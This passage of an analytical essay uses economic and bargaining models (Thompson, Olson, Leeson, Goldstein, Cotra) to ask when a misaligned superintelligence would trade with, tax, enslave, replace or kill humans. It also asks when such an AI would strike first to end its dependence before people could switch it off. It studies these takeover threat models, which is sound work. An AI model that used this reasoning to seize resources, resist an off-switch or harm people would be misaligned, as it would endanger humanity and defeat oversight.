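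According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't explain what we want or that we would give them something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to us, so the main obstacle to our trading with ants wouldn't stop it from trading with humans. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the hopeful side of this analogy, in which an AI has opportunity costs and might therefore find even weak trading partners useful. If so, the model also implies that human work is worth as much to the AI as the compute it would need to do the same work.

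The comparison with ants fails because of that price. Ants would be worth hiring because we have no machines that can do their work, such as turning $5 worth of sugar into a clean drainpipe. The AI in the first example can use the human's energy to make videos itself, and does it 500 times better than the human. Being able to communicate removes one obstacle to trade, but it doesn't give the weaker party anything to sell.

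Grace concedes most of this. She thinks AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that we will then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. But she doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and people might remain useful in a range of niches for some time after that. How long depends on how quickly a powerful AI can build what it lacks.

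She also argues that even if a superintelligence were so far above us that we couldn't grasp what it wanted, some useful bargains would be simple enough to make. If we could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving at once, both sides would gain, and the ants wouldn't need any skills. We could likewise offer to keep out of a superintelligence's way. What it would give us in return depends on how much trouble it would otherwise have removing us. We might give the ants some honey to save ourselves an afternoon of putting down poison, but not if we could clear the kitchen by pressing a button.

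## Pay, tax or seize: how a stronger party chooses

Ricardo's theorem leaves out robbery, but other economists have studied it closely, because kings, warlords and armed traders have all had to decide how much to take from people who couldn't stop them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies their work to a misaligned superintelligence. (He is not the Thompson who replied to Restrepo.) The economics blog Marginal Revolution publicised an earlier version in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), with a complaint that the people who expect AI to bring doom had failed to produce serious models.

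Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either pay for the zinc or steal it. He assumes that human output is worth having because of comparative advantage, since an AI busy designing nanomachines might prefer to leave zinc production to humans. He then weakens the humans' position one case at a time and works out what the AI would do.

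### Humans who can punish

At first the AI is strong enough to steal but not to escape punishment. Governments can fine it, cap its electricity and compute, or cut off its internet access. It would rather steal than trade, but it trades if it expects to be punished for stealing.

The AI should expect humans to punish a theft only if the stolen goods are worth more to them than recovering the goods would cost. If stolen zinc is worth 10 to them and recovering it would cost 30, they will let the theft go. The AI can foresee this, so it steals. If the zinc were worth 50, they would act, so the AI would pay the market price instead. Thompson compares the unpunished thefts to the crime every society puts up with because stamping it out would be too expensive.

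In this case, people keep their property and their governments, and they get a fair price for what they sell. But Thompson assumes that punishment works whenever humans attempt it. If the AI instead has some chance of getting away with theft, and trade is worth 20 to it, a successful theft 100, and a punished one −50, it would steal whenever it put its chance of success above 47%. A harsher punishment would raise that threshold, but a growing AI would also get better at theft.

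### A market for theft

Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control a territory. Humans can move some of their zinc production from one territory to another. The AI can now skim, taking part of the zinc and leaving enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, people start leaving for good and its income drops, so a sufficiently patient AI skims. Thompson traces the logic to Charles Tiebout's 1956 paper on local government spending, in which residents who dislike one town's taxes and services can move to another.

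Humans lose some of their output every year under this arrangement and get nothing in return, but the threat of leaving limits how much they lose. The threat works only if an AI that can take whatever it likes is somehow unable to stop people at the border, and if a rival AI would take less from them. Thompson suggests a rival might take less because it needed less zinc or was more benevolent. The threat fails if the AIs collude, because people then have nowhere better to go.

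### The settled bandit

Thompson discusses humans trapped under a single AI by drawing on Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which explains why people might prefer a thief who stays. Olson had been reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most of the people he taxed apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them continually.

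A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since he won't be around to collect later. People who expect to be robbed this way have little reason to produce. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share every year, and he collects more in total if he leaves people a reason to work. He also gains by banning the murder of his taxpayers and by providing public goods that raise their output. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle.

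He still taxes for his own gain, raising the rate until a further rise would shrink the economy so much that he collected less. If that happens at a rate of one-third, the last dollar of tax he collects reduces national income by three dollars, one of which he would have collected anyway.

Thompson gives his AI the same choice. Let S be what it gains by seizing everything at once, T what it collects each year by taxing, and s what it can take each year from people it has already ruined. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. If δ is the AI's yearly discount factor, taxing forever is worth

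T + δT + δ²T + … = T ÷ (1 − δ),

and seizing everything, then living on the remains, is worth

S + δs ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that the AI does at least as well by taxing if

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up in the first year by not seizing everything, and the denominator is how far its income falls after a seizure. With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the threshold is 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values the taxes at 300 and the seizure at 145, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.7, it values the taxes at 100 and the seizure at about 112, so it seizes.

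An agent with a factor of 0.74 is very impatient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns that building short-sighted AIs on purpose could backfire.

Even an AI that lives a long time might not hold power securely. Suppose it doesn't care whether a gain comes now or later, but each year it has a 30% chance of losing the territory to someone else. It should count next year's taxes at 70% of their value, and with the numbers above it should seize everything. Olson saw the same problem in monarchies. A king who expects to rule for only one more year gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's tax on it, so his subjects have a selfish reason to wish him a long life.

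Some evidence for this comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where by 2009 armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting a number of remote villages. An international military operation then permanently ended their ability to tax. In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues found that the same groups then violently plundered the villages. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues present this as a trade-off for a weak state, because stopping rebels from taxing may lead them to plunder. People who resisted a superintelligence could make the same mistake if they threatened its future income but left it able to rob them.

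An objection to Olson is that real settled bandits, such as Stalin and Mao, haven't behaved much like businesses (Marginal Revolution, *Are stationary bandits better?*, 2006). This seems less of a problem for Thompson, since a paperclip maximiser is much closer to a profit-maximiser than Stalin was.

Olson's doubts about promises apply more directly to an AI. Thompson suggests that the AI might do better still by committing to limits on what it takes, such as a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who felt secure would produce more. But Olson thought no autocrat's promises could be completely credible, because an autocrat can by definition overrule any court. The same would be true of an AI strong enough to be in this position.

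So at best, humans taxed by a single AI would live like well-managed livestock. They would have no say in how it ran things. It would leave them enough of their output to keep the tax coming in, and would look after their health for the same reason. On this argument, the AI would have no reason to spare people too old or ill to produce anything, unless killing them would upset the others enough to reduce output.

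### Goods that don't exist yet

Thompson finally considers an AI that gets only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc, and so has no future taxes to protect. His model comes from Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which studies trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Armed caravans travelled inland to collect ivory, beeswax and rubber from villages. They were often stronger than the villages, partly because they controlled the supply of guns, and the villagers couldn't easily move away.

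The villagers protected themselves by keeping very little in stock. A caravan that wanted ivory or rubber had to pay in advance and then wait, sometimes for years, while people collected it. Once it had paid, the caravan had a reason to keep its debtors alive and deter other caravans from attacking them. The villagers generally took their advances in goods they used up quickly, such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol, so the caravan couldn't steal the payment back.

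In Thompson's version, humans produce only enough zinc for their own needs. The AI can steal that, ignore the humans, or pay now for zinc they will produce later. Let E be what the zinc is worth to the AI on delivery, I what it gains by ignoring humans and doing something else, and β its discount factor over the wait. It pays in advance if

β ≥ I ÷ E.

When E is 50 and I is 40, the AI pays if its discount factor β is at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves the humans alone, and they stay at subsistence level.

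This does not seem to be the bleakest case under Thompson's own payoffs, although he describes it that way. If the AI is patient enough, humans get the full gains from trade, as they did when they could punish theft. Even being ignored and left at subsistence level is better for them than having their zinc taken.

Humans do this well only because they have so little worth stealing. Leeson worked out what happens when people can't hide their wealth, as in communities that held much of it in slaves and livestock. If a raid would bring in W, and W is more than the caravan could earn by staying at home, the patience needed rises to W ÷ E. If W is greater than E, the caravan raids however patient it is. The historical record fits this. Credit agreements rarely appear in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, and become common as ivory, rubber and wax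 take over. (Congolese militias responded to the same difference. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, found that a rise in demand for coltan, which is too bulky to hide, led them to settle at the mines, while a rise in demand for gold led them to settle in the villages where miners spent their earnings.)

Thompson assumes here that the AI gains less by stealing from people at subsistence level than by trading with them. For the trapped humans he assumed the opposite, that the AI gains more by taking even what ruined people have left than by trading. If that were also true here, the AI would never pay in advance.

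Humans would probably find it hard to keep W low when dealing with a superintelligence. They could stop mining zinc, but they couldn't hide the deposits. Leeson's villagers were safe because the rubber stayed in the forest until someone collected it, and the caravans wanted the villagers to do that. An AI with its own mining machines could extract the zinc itself.

Even where the credit arrangement works, it may not pay humans well. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could have offered villagers barely more than they got from subsistence, but some villagers bargained for much more. One traveller complained that people already had so much cloth that they would either sell him nothing or charge more than he could afford.

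### Machines on human land

In Thompson's condition for taxing, s is small because ruined people produce little. He doesn't consider what else the AI might do with the land and energy those people were using. The following extension, which isn't in his paper, makes one change to his condition.

Suppose that after seizing everything the AI gets rid of the humans and puts its own machines in their place. Let r be what the machines earn it each year from the same land and energy, after their running costs. Replacing s with r, the AI taxes only if

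δ(S − r) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100 and T = 30 as before, the patience needed rises quickly as r approaches T:

| Yearly earnings from machines (r) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None |

If r is 60, seizing gives the AI 100 in the first year and 60 in each later year, while taxing gives it 30 every year. Seizing yields more every year, so it is the better choice however the AI weighs one year against another. At a discount factor of 0.9, seizing is worth 640 and taxing 300. At 0.99, the figures are 6,040 and 3,000.

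Patience can even lead an AI to kill people. Suppose that clearing the land and building the machines costs 150, so that the AI ends up 50 worse off in the first year. With a discount factor of 0.7, replacing people is worth 90 and taxing them is worth 100, so the AI leaves them in place. With a factor of 0.8, replacing them is worth 190 and taxing them is worth 150, so a more patient AI makes the investment. Thompson is optimistic mainly because a superintelligence would be patient, but once r is greater than T, patience makes replacing people more attractive.

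This can happen even if the machines are less productive than people, because a taxed population keeps part of its output, while the AI only has to cover the machines' running costs, which are already deducted from r. If the best tax rate is one-third, r exceeds T when machines produce a little over a third as much as people on the same land. In the cat-video example, an AI that took every video the human made would still get only one for each 500 it could have made itself.

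The AI only has to compare the taxes with r, so it doesn't help that r would be tiny beside the income of an AI that had the rest of the Sun's light. The taxes would be tiny too, because they would come out of Earth's same small share. Such a comparison can go against keeping captives. Olson says hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to take slaves, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to cover the cost of guarding them.

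Being able to leave would no longer protect people either. An AI that could earn more from the land without people would benefit if they left, and a rival with similar machines would have no reason to give them land. Withholding output would also fail, because the land would be worth more to the AI than anything people promised to produce on it. Thompson concludes that full predation requires punishment, exit and patience all to fail at once. If r is greater than T, only punishment has to fail.

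While the AI has few machines that can run without human help, r could be well below T, and Thompson's original condition would be roughly right. But r would rise as the machines improved.

### Slavery, and an AI that needs nothing

One of the two objections Thompson answers is that the AI might enslave people instead of taxing them. He replies that a slave-owner has the same kind of interest in his slaves as the settled bandit has in his subjects. A patient owner would avoid torture if it reduced output, and would provide food, healthcare and education wherever they paid for themselves.

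This account of the incentives may be correct, but it offers little comfort. An AI that owned people could decide what they learn, where they live and whether they have children. Slaves would also be no safer from replacement than taxpayers, because the AI would compare what it got from them with what machines could produce from the same resources.

The other objection is that a superintelligence might be self-sufficient and want nothing humans produce. It could still do them enormous harm by accident, for example by polluting the air. Thompson suggests that people might bribe it to stop, following Ronald Coase's 1960 work on bargains over harmful side effects. He argues that people would have a stronger incentive to find a way of paying if the harm were worse.

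People facing extinction would certainly want to pay an AI to spare them, but a bribe could work only if they had something the AI wanted and could neither make for itself nor take by force. An AI with no use for anything humans own would have no reason to accept a bribe. If it did want something of theirs and was strong enough to ignore their governments, it could seize it without paying.

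## The period when an AI still depends on people

An AI could get more from Earth's land and energy without people only if its machines could run without people, which today's machines can't. If everyone died tomorrow, the power stations would stop, and so would every AI. Until machines can run without people, even an AI indifferent to humans has a strong reason to keep many of them alive.

### What people do for an AI

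In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. AIs would reach it when they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

Without people, AIs would first have to keep the power on and repair, then eventually replace, the power stations, the chips and the buildings that house them. More efficient software would let them run some extra copies of themselves on existing hardware. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need new sources of energy and materials, and some protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

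AIs also need people to own data centres and sign the contracts for their electricity, because the law doesn't let an AI do either. This is probably the easiest need to escape, because an AI could act through a company or a human accomplice, and one that had already taken over wouldn't need legal ownership or contracts.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. Lee agrees, but neither has counted. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number as it falls. It is also hard to say where the chain ends, since chip engineers need farmers and doctors.

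Some of the knowledge these people contribute has never been written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He points to the thousands of people in Taiwan who each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies have a commercial reason to train AIs on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. If she is wrong, an AI that killed the engineers early might not survive.

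### When machines can manage alone

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra distinguishes three stages of automation. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can barely keep producing without people. No major industry has reached this stage. Tractors have made farming vastly more productive, but if all the farm workers stopped, output would still fall to zero. At parity, removing the AIs would slow an industry more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed it up, because their work would no longer justify feeding them and dealing with them.

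In the preservation test, an AI that hasn't reached adequacy has no substitute for people, so S is zero and B is everything it has. At supremacy, B − S has fallen below C. But a patient AI could do without people much sooner than that. Suppose that at some point after adequacy, killing everyone would set its industry back ten years. At Ord's rate, that delay would lose it one part in 500 million of the resources it could ever reach. If it thought people had more than a one in 500 million chance of ruining its plans, and it couldn't confine them at a smaller loss, it would accept the delay.

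Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody can tell how irreplaceable the remaining humans are. That uncertainty would protect people somewhat. An AI that killed them in the mistaken belief that it could survive without them would destroy itself, so it would have a reason to wait until it was well past the point of needing them.

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and probably will within ten. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robots. Lee thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones and that robots wear out too quickly, whereas a human body can work for decades. Even after a good prototype exists, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to deploy cheap, repairable copies around the world. Cotra thinks today's robots are held back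 mainly by their software, which is improving faster than their hardware. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

Evidence from existing robots gives Lee's view some support. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and that their main limitation is difficulty coping with new objects, places and tasks. Speed matters less because robots can work longer hours. A robot that is five times slower than a person does as much in a 20-hour day as the person does in four hours.

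There are also very few humanoid robots. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the cost of one at about $100,000 and production at perhaps 10,000 a year. If production doubled every year, the total would pass 30 million in the twelfth year, ignoring any that broke. Factory capacity doesn't seem to be the main constraint at present. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Agility Robotics had a factory that could build over 10,000 robots a year but expected to ship only "hundreds" in 2025.

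Production could grow much faster once robots were good enough to replace workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the growth rate using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost and that no other new technologies emerge. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work, so investors would spend heavily on robots. A fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

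Getting to that point would take longer, because today's economy has few robots and few of the tools for making them. Binder finds that overall production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years. But the number of robots produced would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, about the number of people in Cotra's guess. If Binder is right, an AI might need human physical labor for less than a decade after it stops needing human intellectual work. His tables don't show when such an AI will arrive. They also don't show whether Lee is right about hands and worn-out motors, because Binder assumes that adequate robots would be fairly easy to build.

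The AI would need fewer and fewer people over time. Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. An AI content with today's output could instead make do with a twentieth of today's workforce. Lee thinks the number of people needed would stay large because the remaining jobs are scattered. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile. Cotra worries about the number falling to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then get by with a few people it had coerced or won over.

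Nor do people have to be in charge to be useful. Cotra thinks AIs could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on humans for physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them, a decade or more before robots could replace them. (He hopes they wouldn't put up with it.)

### Why a deal could fall apart

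While an AI needs people and people can still hurt it, both sides would lose a great deal by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model from political science to ask whether they would fight anyway.

Two parties, A and B, are in conflict over resources worth 1 in total. If they go to war, A wins with probability p, and the winner gets everything except a fraction d that the war destroys. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to only 1 − d, so both do better with any deal that gives A a share between

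p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

If A and B are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so any split between 40:60 and 60:40 is better for both. Goldstein gives the upper limit of A's share as (1 − p)(1 − d), where p is A's chance of winning and d is the fraction destroyed. That formula is B's expected gain from war, so this appears to be a slip.

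But humans and an AI may disagree about who would win a war. If each side puts its own chances at 70%, each expects 0.56 from war, and no deal can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its odds of winning a war, there are no past wars between humans and AIs to go by, and each side has a reason to bluff. Some people may also be unable to believe that an AI could beat them.

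Deals can fail even when both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, if one side is getting stronger. Suppose humans and an AI have resources worth 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of both amounts and give the winner the remaining 160. A war next year would destroy a fifth of that year's 100. Humans have an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 5% chance next year.

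Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 160 = 128 to humans and 32 to the AI. Both would prefer a deal in which humans get 75 each year and the AI gets 25, since this gives them 150 and 50. But next year the AI could expect 0.95 × 80 = 76 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 25. Humans can see that they will then get at most 24. Even if the AI offered them all 100 this year, they would get at most 124 in total, less than the 128 they expect from fighting now. So humans attack now, although both sides know that the war will destroy 40.

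The AI might foresee this and attack first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are the most dangerous, because gradual ones may leave time to renegotiate. Some compromises would themselves shift power. Humans might want an off-switch and the AI might want permission to improve itself, but whichever side gave way would be weaker in the next round of bargaining.

The period when an AI still depends on people is less safe than it looks, because people are most useful to the AI just when they have the strongest reason to stop it. The AI also has a strong reason to end its dependence before they stop it. War would badly harm the AI at this stage, since it could lose the workers and power stations it runs on, but every robot it builds reduces that harm.

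Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He compares conflict with a vastly stronger AI to people stepping on anthills, where there is nothing to bargain about. By the same formula, if the AI is certain to win, p is 1, and the most that humans can get from a deal is d, the fraction that a war would destroy. Once the AI can kill everyone while losing almost nothing itself, d is close to zero.

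Goldstein also suggests making peace more valuable by encouraging trade. He and Peter Salib have proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. An AI would have much more reason to cooperate if people couldn't confiscate everything it made, and it would have something to lose in a war. It could also expect people to keep dealing with it if it kept its promises. Goldstein cites the view that a rising power with a profitable trading relationship has less reason to demand new terms.

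This might work well with an AI that stayed roughly as strong as people. But the law protects people from the AI only while somebody can enforce a judgment against it, and the shift in power that ruined the deal above would end that protection too. An AI with property rights could also buy robot factories and mines, so the trade that made people useful to it one year might help it replace them the next. Refusing it those rights might not prevent this, since it could work through human owners, but granting them would remove one of the things it needs people for.

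### Bees and spare hands

Optimists sometimes compare people to bees, which humans could wipe out but protect because they pollinate crops. Bees didn't have to negotiate for this protection or know that they were useful. Similarly, Ethiopian wolves leave the young of gelada monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch when the monkeys are around. On this view, a more capable AI would be better at killing us but also better at finding ways to cooperate with us, so there is no reason to expect its greater ability to make things worse.

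This symmetry is imperfect because greater ability also makes it easier to build substitutes, whereas a wolf can't invent a better way of catching rodents. Bees are useful to farmers, as Grace's ants would be, because nobody has a cheap machine to do their work. How long people could stay useful to an AI in this way depends on how soon machines can run its industry. Even while it needs some people, it may have no instrumental reason to protect the rest, just as a farmer who needs honeybees has no commercial reason to protect a wild bee that never visits his crops.

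A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that people would be useful as a backup even after machines could do everything. A solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a global malfunction could disable all the machines at once. Human bodies might be unharmed, and people could then repair the machines. The argument depends on people and robots being unlikely to fail for the same reason, not on people being better than robots at anything.

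Even a small benefit could matter. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is one in a million, and the chance that people could restart the machines when the best other backup couldn't is one in a thousand. Keeping people would then improve the AI's prospects by one part in a billion, about 60 times what it would lose by delaying its expansion for a month to shelter them.

But the people would have to know how to do the repairs. If Lee is right about chip factories, idle people with a library of manuals might need decades to get one working, so the AI would have to train its caretakers on real equipment. That would give them a chance to sabotage it, and if this added even one part in a billion to the risk of losing everything, the benefit would be gone. They might also decide to leave the disabled AI off. The writer A. Nobody expects the AI to deal with this by keeping its caretakers few,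 comfortable and completely dependent on it, so that they would be desperate to get it running again.

A. Nobody concedes that an AI wouldn't really need such caretakers and could almost certainly design something better. It might store shielded robots, switched off until an emergency, or build spare systems on a different design. Once it had copies around other stars, no solar flare could threaten them all. A flaw in its software could still spread to every copy, so people might keep some value for longer as a backup against that. It is much less clear, though, that a thousand caretakers could repair an AI they didn't understand.

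### Rulers who don't need their people

Some governments already get their money without relying on most of their citizens' work. Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could have a similar effect on every country. A government that lives on taxes has the settled bandit's reason to keep its people productive, but one that lives on oil does not. Drago and Laine fear that states and companies with AI to do all the work would neglect people in the same way.

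They are writing about humans in control of AI, who might at least care about other humans. Binder makes a similar comparison and adds that governments have needed their citizens as soldiers. An automated army would remove that need as well.

Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since then. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

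Eibl and Hertog think that rulers of oil-rich states spend money on the public when they fear losing power, and that the less they fear it, the more they keep for themselves and a small circle. So a ruler's treatment of people doesn't depend only on whether he needs their labour. Norway, for example, gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, but its voters can still remove the government. People facing a misaligned superintelligence would have no votes, and would soon have no credible way to threaten it. While they could still threaten it, it might protect itself with guards instead of providing hospitals, because guards could cost less.

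Drago and Laine's other main example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is weaker. They note that the country has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals and is among the poorest in the world. But those minerals are still in the ground, where they earn the government nothing, and the World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote, attributes the country's poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

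Even the neglectful ruler in Equatorial Guinea didn't exterminate his people, and child mortality fell sharply. This is only limited reassurance about a superintelligence, because oil states still need some people to work the wells and guard the palace, and a ruler whose money comes from oil gains little by clearing everyone else off the land. A superintelligence with enough robots would need no workers or guards, and it could use the land.

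## Humans as a source of information

An AI with enough robots wouldn't need people to run its power stations, but it might still want to learn from humans. It could study them, as biologists study other animals, or consult them about what it should try to achieve. We need a way to measure the value of information to know whether either would give it a reason to keep people alive.

### When learning pays

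Decision theorists measure information by how much it improves a choice. An agent that acts at once picks the action with the best expected result. If it learns something first, it can pick a different action for each thing it might learn. The value of information is the difference between the two:

value of information = expected best result after learning − best expected result before learning.

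Suppose an AI is about to spread into space and thinks there is a 10% chance that hostile aliens are within reach. It can go at full speed or build defences first.

| | No hostile aliens (90%) | Hostile aliens (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 20 | 92 |
| Defences first | 90 | 60 | 87 |

If it has to choose now, it goes at full speed and expects 92. If it could first find out for certain whether the aliens were there, it would go at full speed nine times in ten and build defences the tenth time. It would then expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, so finding out is worth 4.

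Free information can be worthless to an ideal agent but cannot have negative value, because the agent can still do whatever it would have done without it. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) gives the same intuition using a grid of numbers, where the sum of the largest number in each column is never less than the largest row total. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931, as had Frank Ramsey in a note he never published.

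One condition of Good's theorem, according to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), is that the agent's choice of action doesn't change how likely the various states of the world are. This can fail when other people are making choices too. Gathering the information also mustn't change the facts. For example, a spy gains little from reading the enemy's battle plan if the enemy notices and writes another. Finally, gathering the information mustn't use up resources or otherwise set the agent back. If the AI had to keep people alive to learn from them, they would use resources and could interfere with its plans while it watched them.

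The theorem also doesn't imply that all knowledge is valuable. An AI could have much left to learn about people and still have no use for any of it. In the example, building defences first is the better choice only if the chance of hostile aliens is above 20%. If years of studying people could raise the AI's estimate to 15% at most, it would go at full speed whatever it found, and the study would have no value for this decision.

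### Clues to what aliens are like

When Sotala asked LessWrong's readers why an AI might always need humans, one claimed that a broad range of superintelligences would study their own origins intensely, because aliens might one day be their biggest threat and humans are an important clue to what aliens could be like. The argument applies even to an AI with no human values, such as one that only wanted as many gold atoms as possible, since it too would want to survive meeting aliens.

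Turchin (2021) suggests in *Message to Any Future AI* that an AI might want people inside simulations of its past to help it solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. He argues that people would be worth more to the AI alive than as atoms. This may well be true, but an AI that killed everyone would gain much less from their atoms than from avoiding a delay and removing a danger.

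The argument from aliens is stronger than the argument from labour because so much could depend on an encounter with aliens. By Ord's figures, an AI that delays its expansion for a month to shelter people loses about one part in 60 billion of what it could reach. If studying people improved its chance of surviving a war with aliens by even one in a billion, the delay would be worth it, but only if the AI couldn't get the same improvement another way.

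Other participants in the discussion suggested other ways an AI could get this information. It could study other AIs and their history, which might be an even better guide to advanced aliens. It could study animals, or create new forms of life to test its theories. It could also simulate humans, or raise a few, under many different conditions, whereas human history happened only once.

There is also a limit to how much any number of people can reveal about aliens, because they all belong to one species. Suppose an AI wants to predict how aggressive an alien species is. On its scale, individual humans differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages of different intelligent species differ with a standard deviation of 3. If it measures n people and guesses that the aliens' average is the same as theirs, its typical error is

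√(3² + 3² + 1²/n).

The first 3² accounts for the possibility that humans are an unusual species, and the second for the possibility that the aliens are. The typical error is about 4.36 if the AI studies one person and 4.243 if it studies a thousand. Studying eight billion people would still leave it at 4.243, but a thorough study of a second intelligent species would reduce it to about 3.7. For this purpose, the AI would therefore want to study a thousand people and then some other species.

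The participants also disagreed about how long people would stay worth studying. One thought that a single generation would produce more than enough data. The argument's proposer thought it would take billions of years to exhaust the subject, but conceded that human history would matter less once the AI had met advanced aliens. Someone else pointed out that even if the subject were never exhausted, studying people would have to remain a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of. If the value of what was left to learn halved every century, it would fall by a factor of a billion in 3,000 years, a short time for an AI that plans to settle other galaxies.

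### Complexity and curiosity

A more general argument starts from the claim that becoming more intelligent helps with nearly any goal. Learning can be seen as compression, in which a mind finds short patterns that account for a lot of detail, so an AI that wants to become more intelligent needs complicated things to learn from. On this view, simulations wouldn't be enough, because the AI would only be working out the consequences of what it already knew. Life on Earth and human civilisation are the richest known source of complexity that isn't simulated, and the AI might need some obscure pattern in human affairs to defeat a rival superintelligence it met in space. It would therefore leave us alone, since interfering would contaminate its data.

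Working out the consequences of what you already know can be very useful, though. A chess program that starts with only the rules already has, in a sense, everything there is to know about chess, yet it plays far better after millions of games against itself. Information can also be complex without being useful. A stream of random numbers is as hard to compress as anything can be, but there is nothing to learn from it. Even an AI that wanted complexity might get more of it by redesigning us or building a chaotic machine than by leaving a society of contented people undisturbed.

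If an AI builds a simulation from false beliefs about people, it won't discover its mistake from the simulation alone, because the simulated people will behave as the AI expects. It has to compare the simulation with something real.

Elon Musk has made the best-known claim of this kind. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed that the safest approach was to make its AI "maximally curious", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He repeated the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying he didn't think humans would be in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, but he thought an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know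 where humanity was going. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* reports that he trusts this idea more than any off-switch.

Musk's AI would differ from the gold maximiser because knowledge would be one of its ends, so it might never have enough. Humans would still be only a means to that end. To be worth preserving, they would have to supply more knowledge than the AI could get by using the same resources in any other way. Musk's comparison of humans with rocks doesn't show that they would, because rocks are only one of the alternatives.

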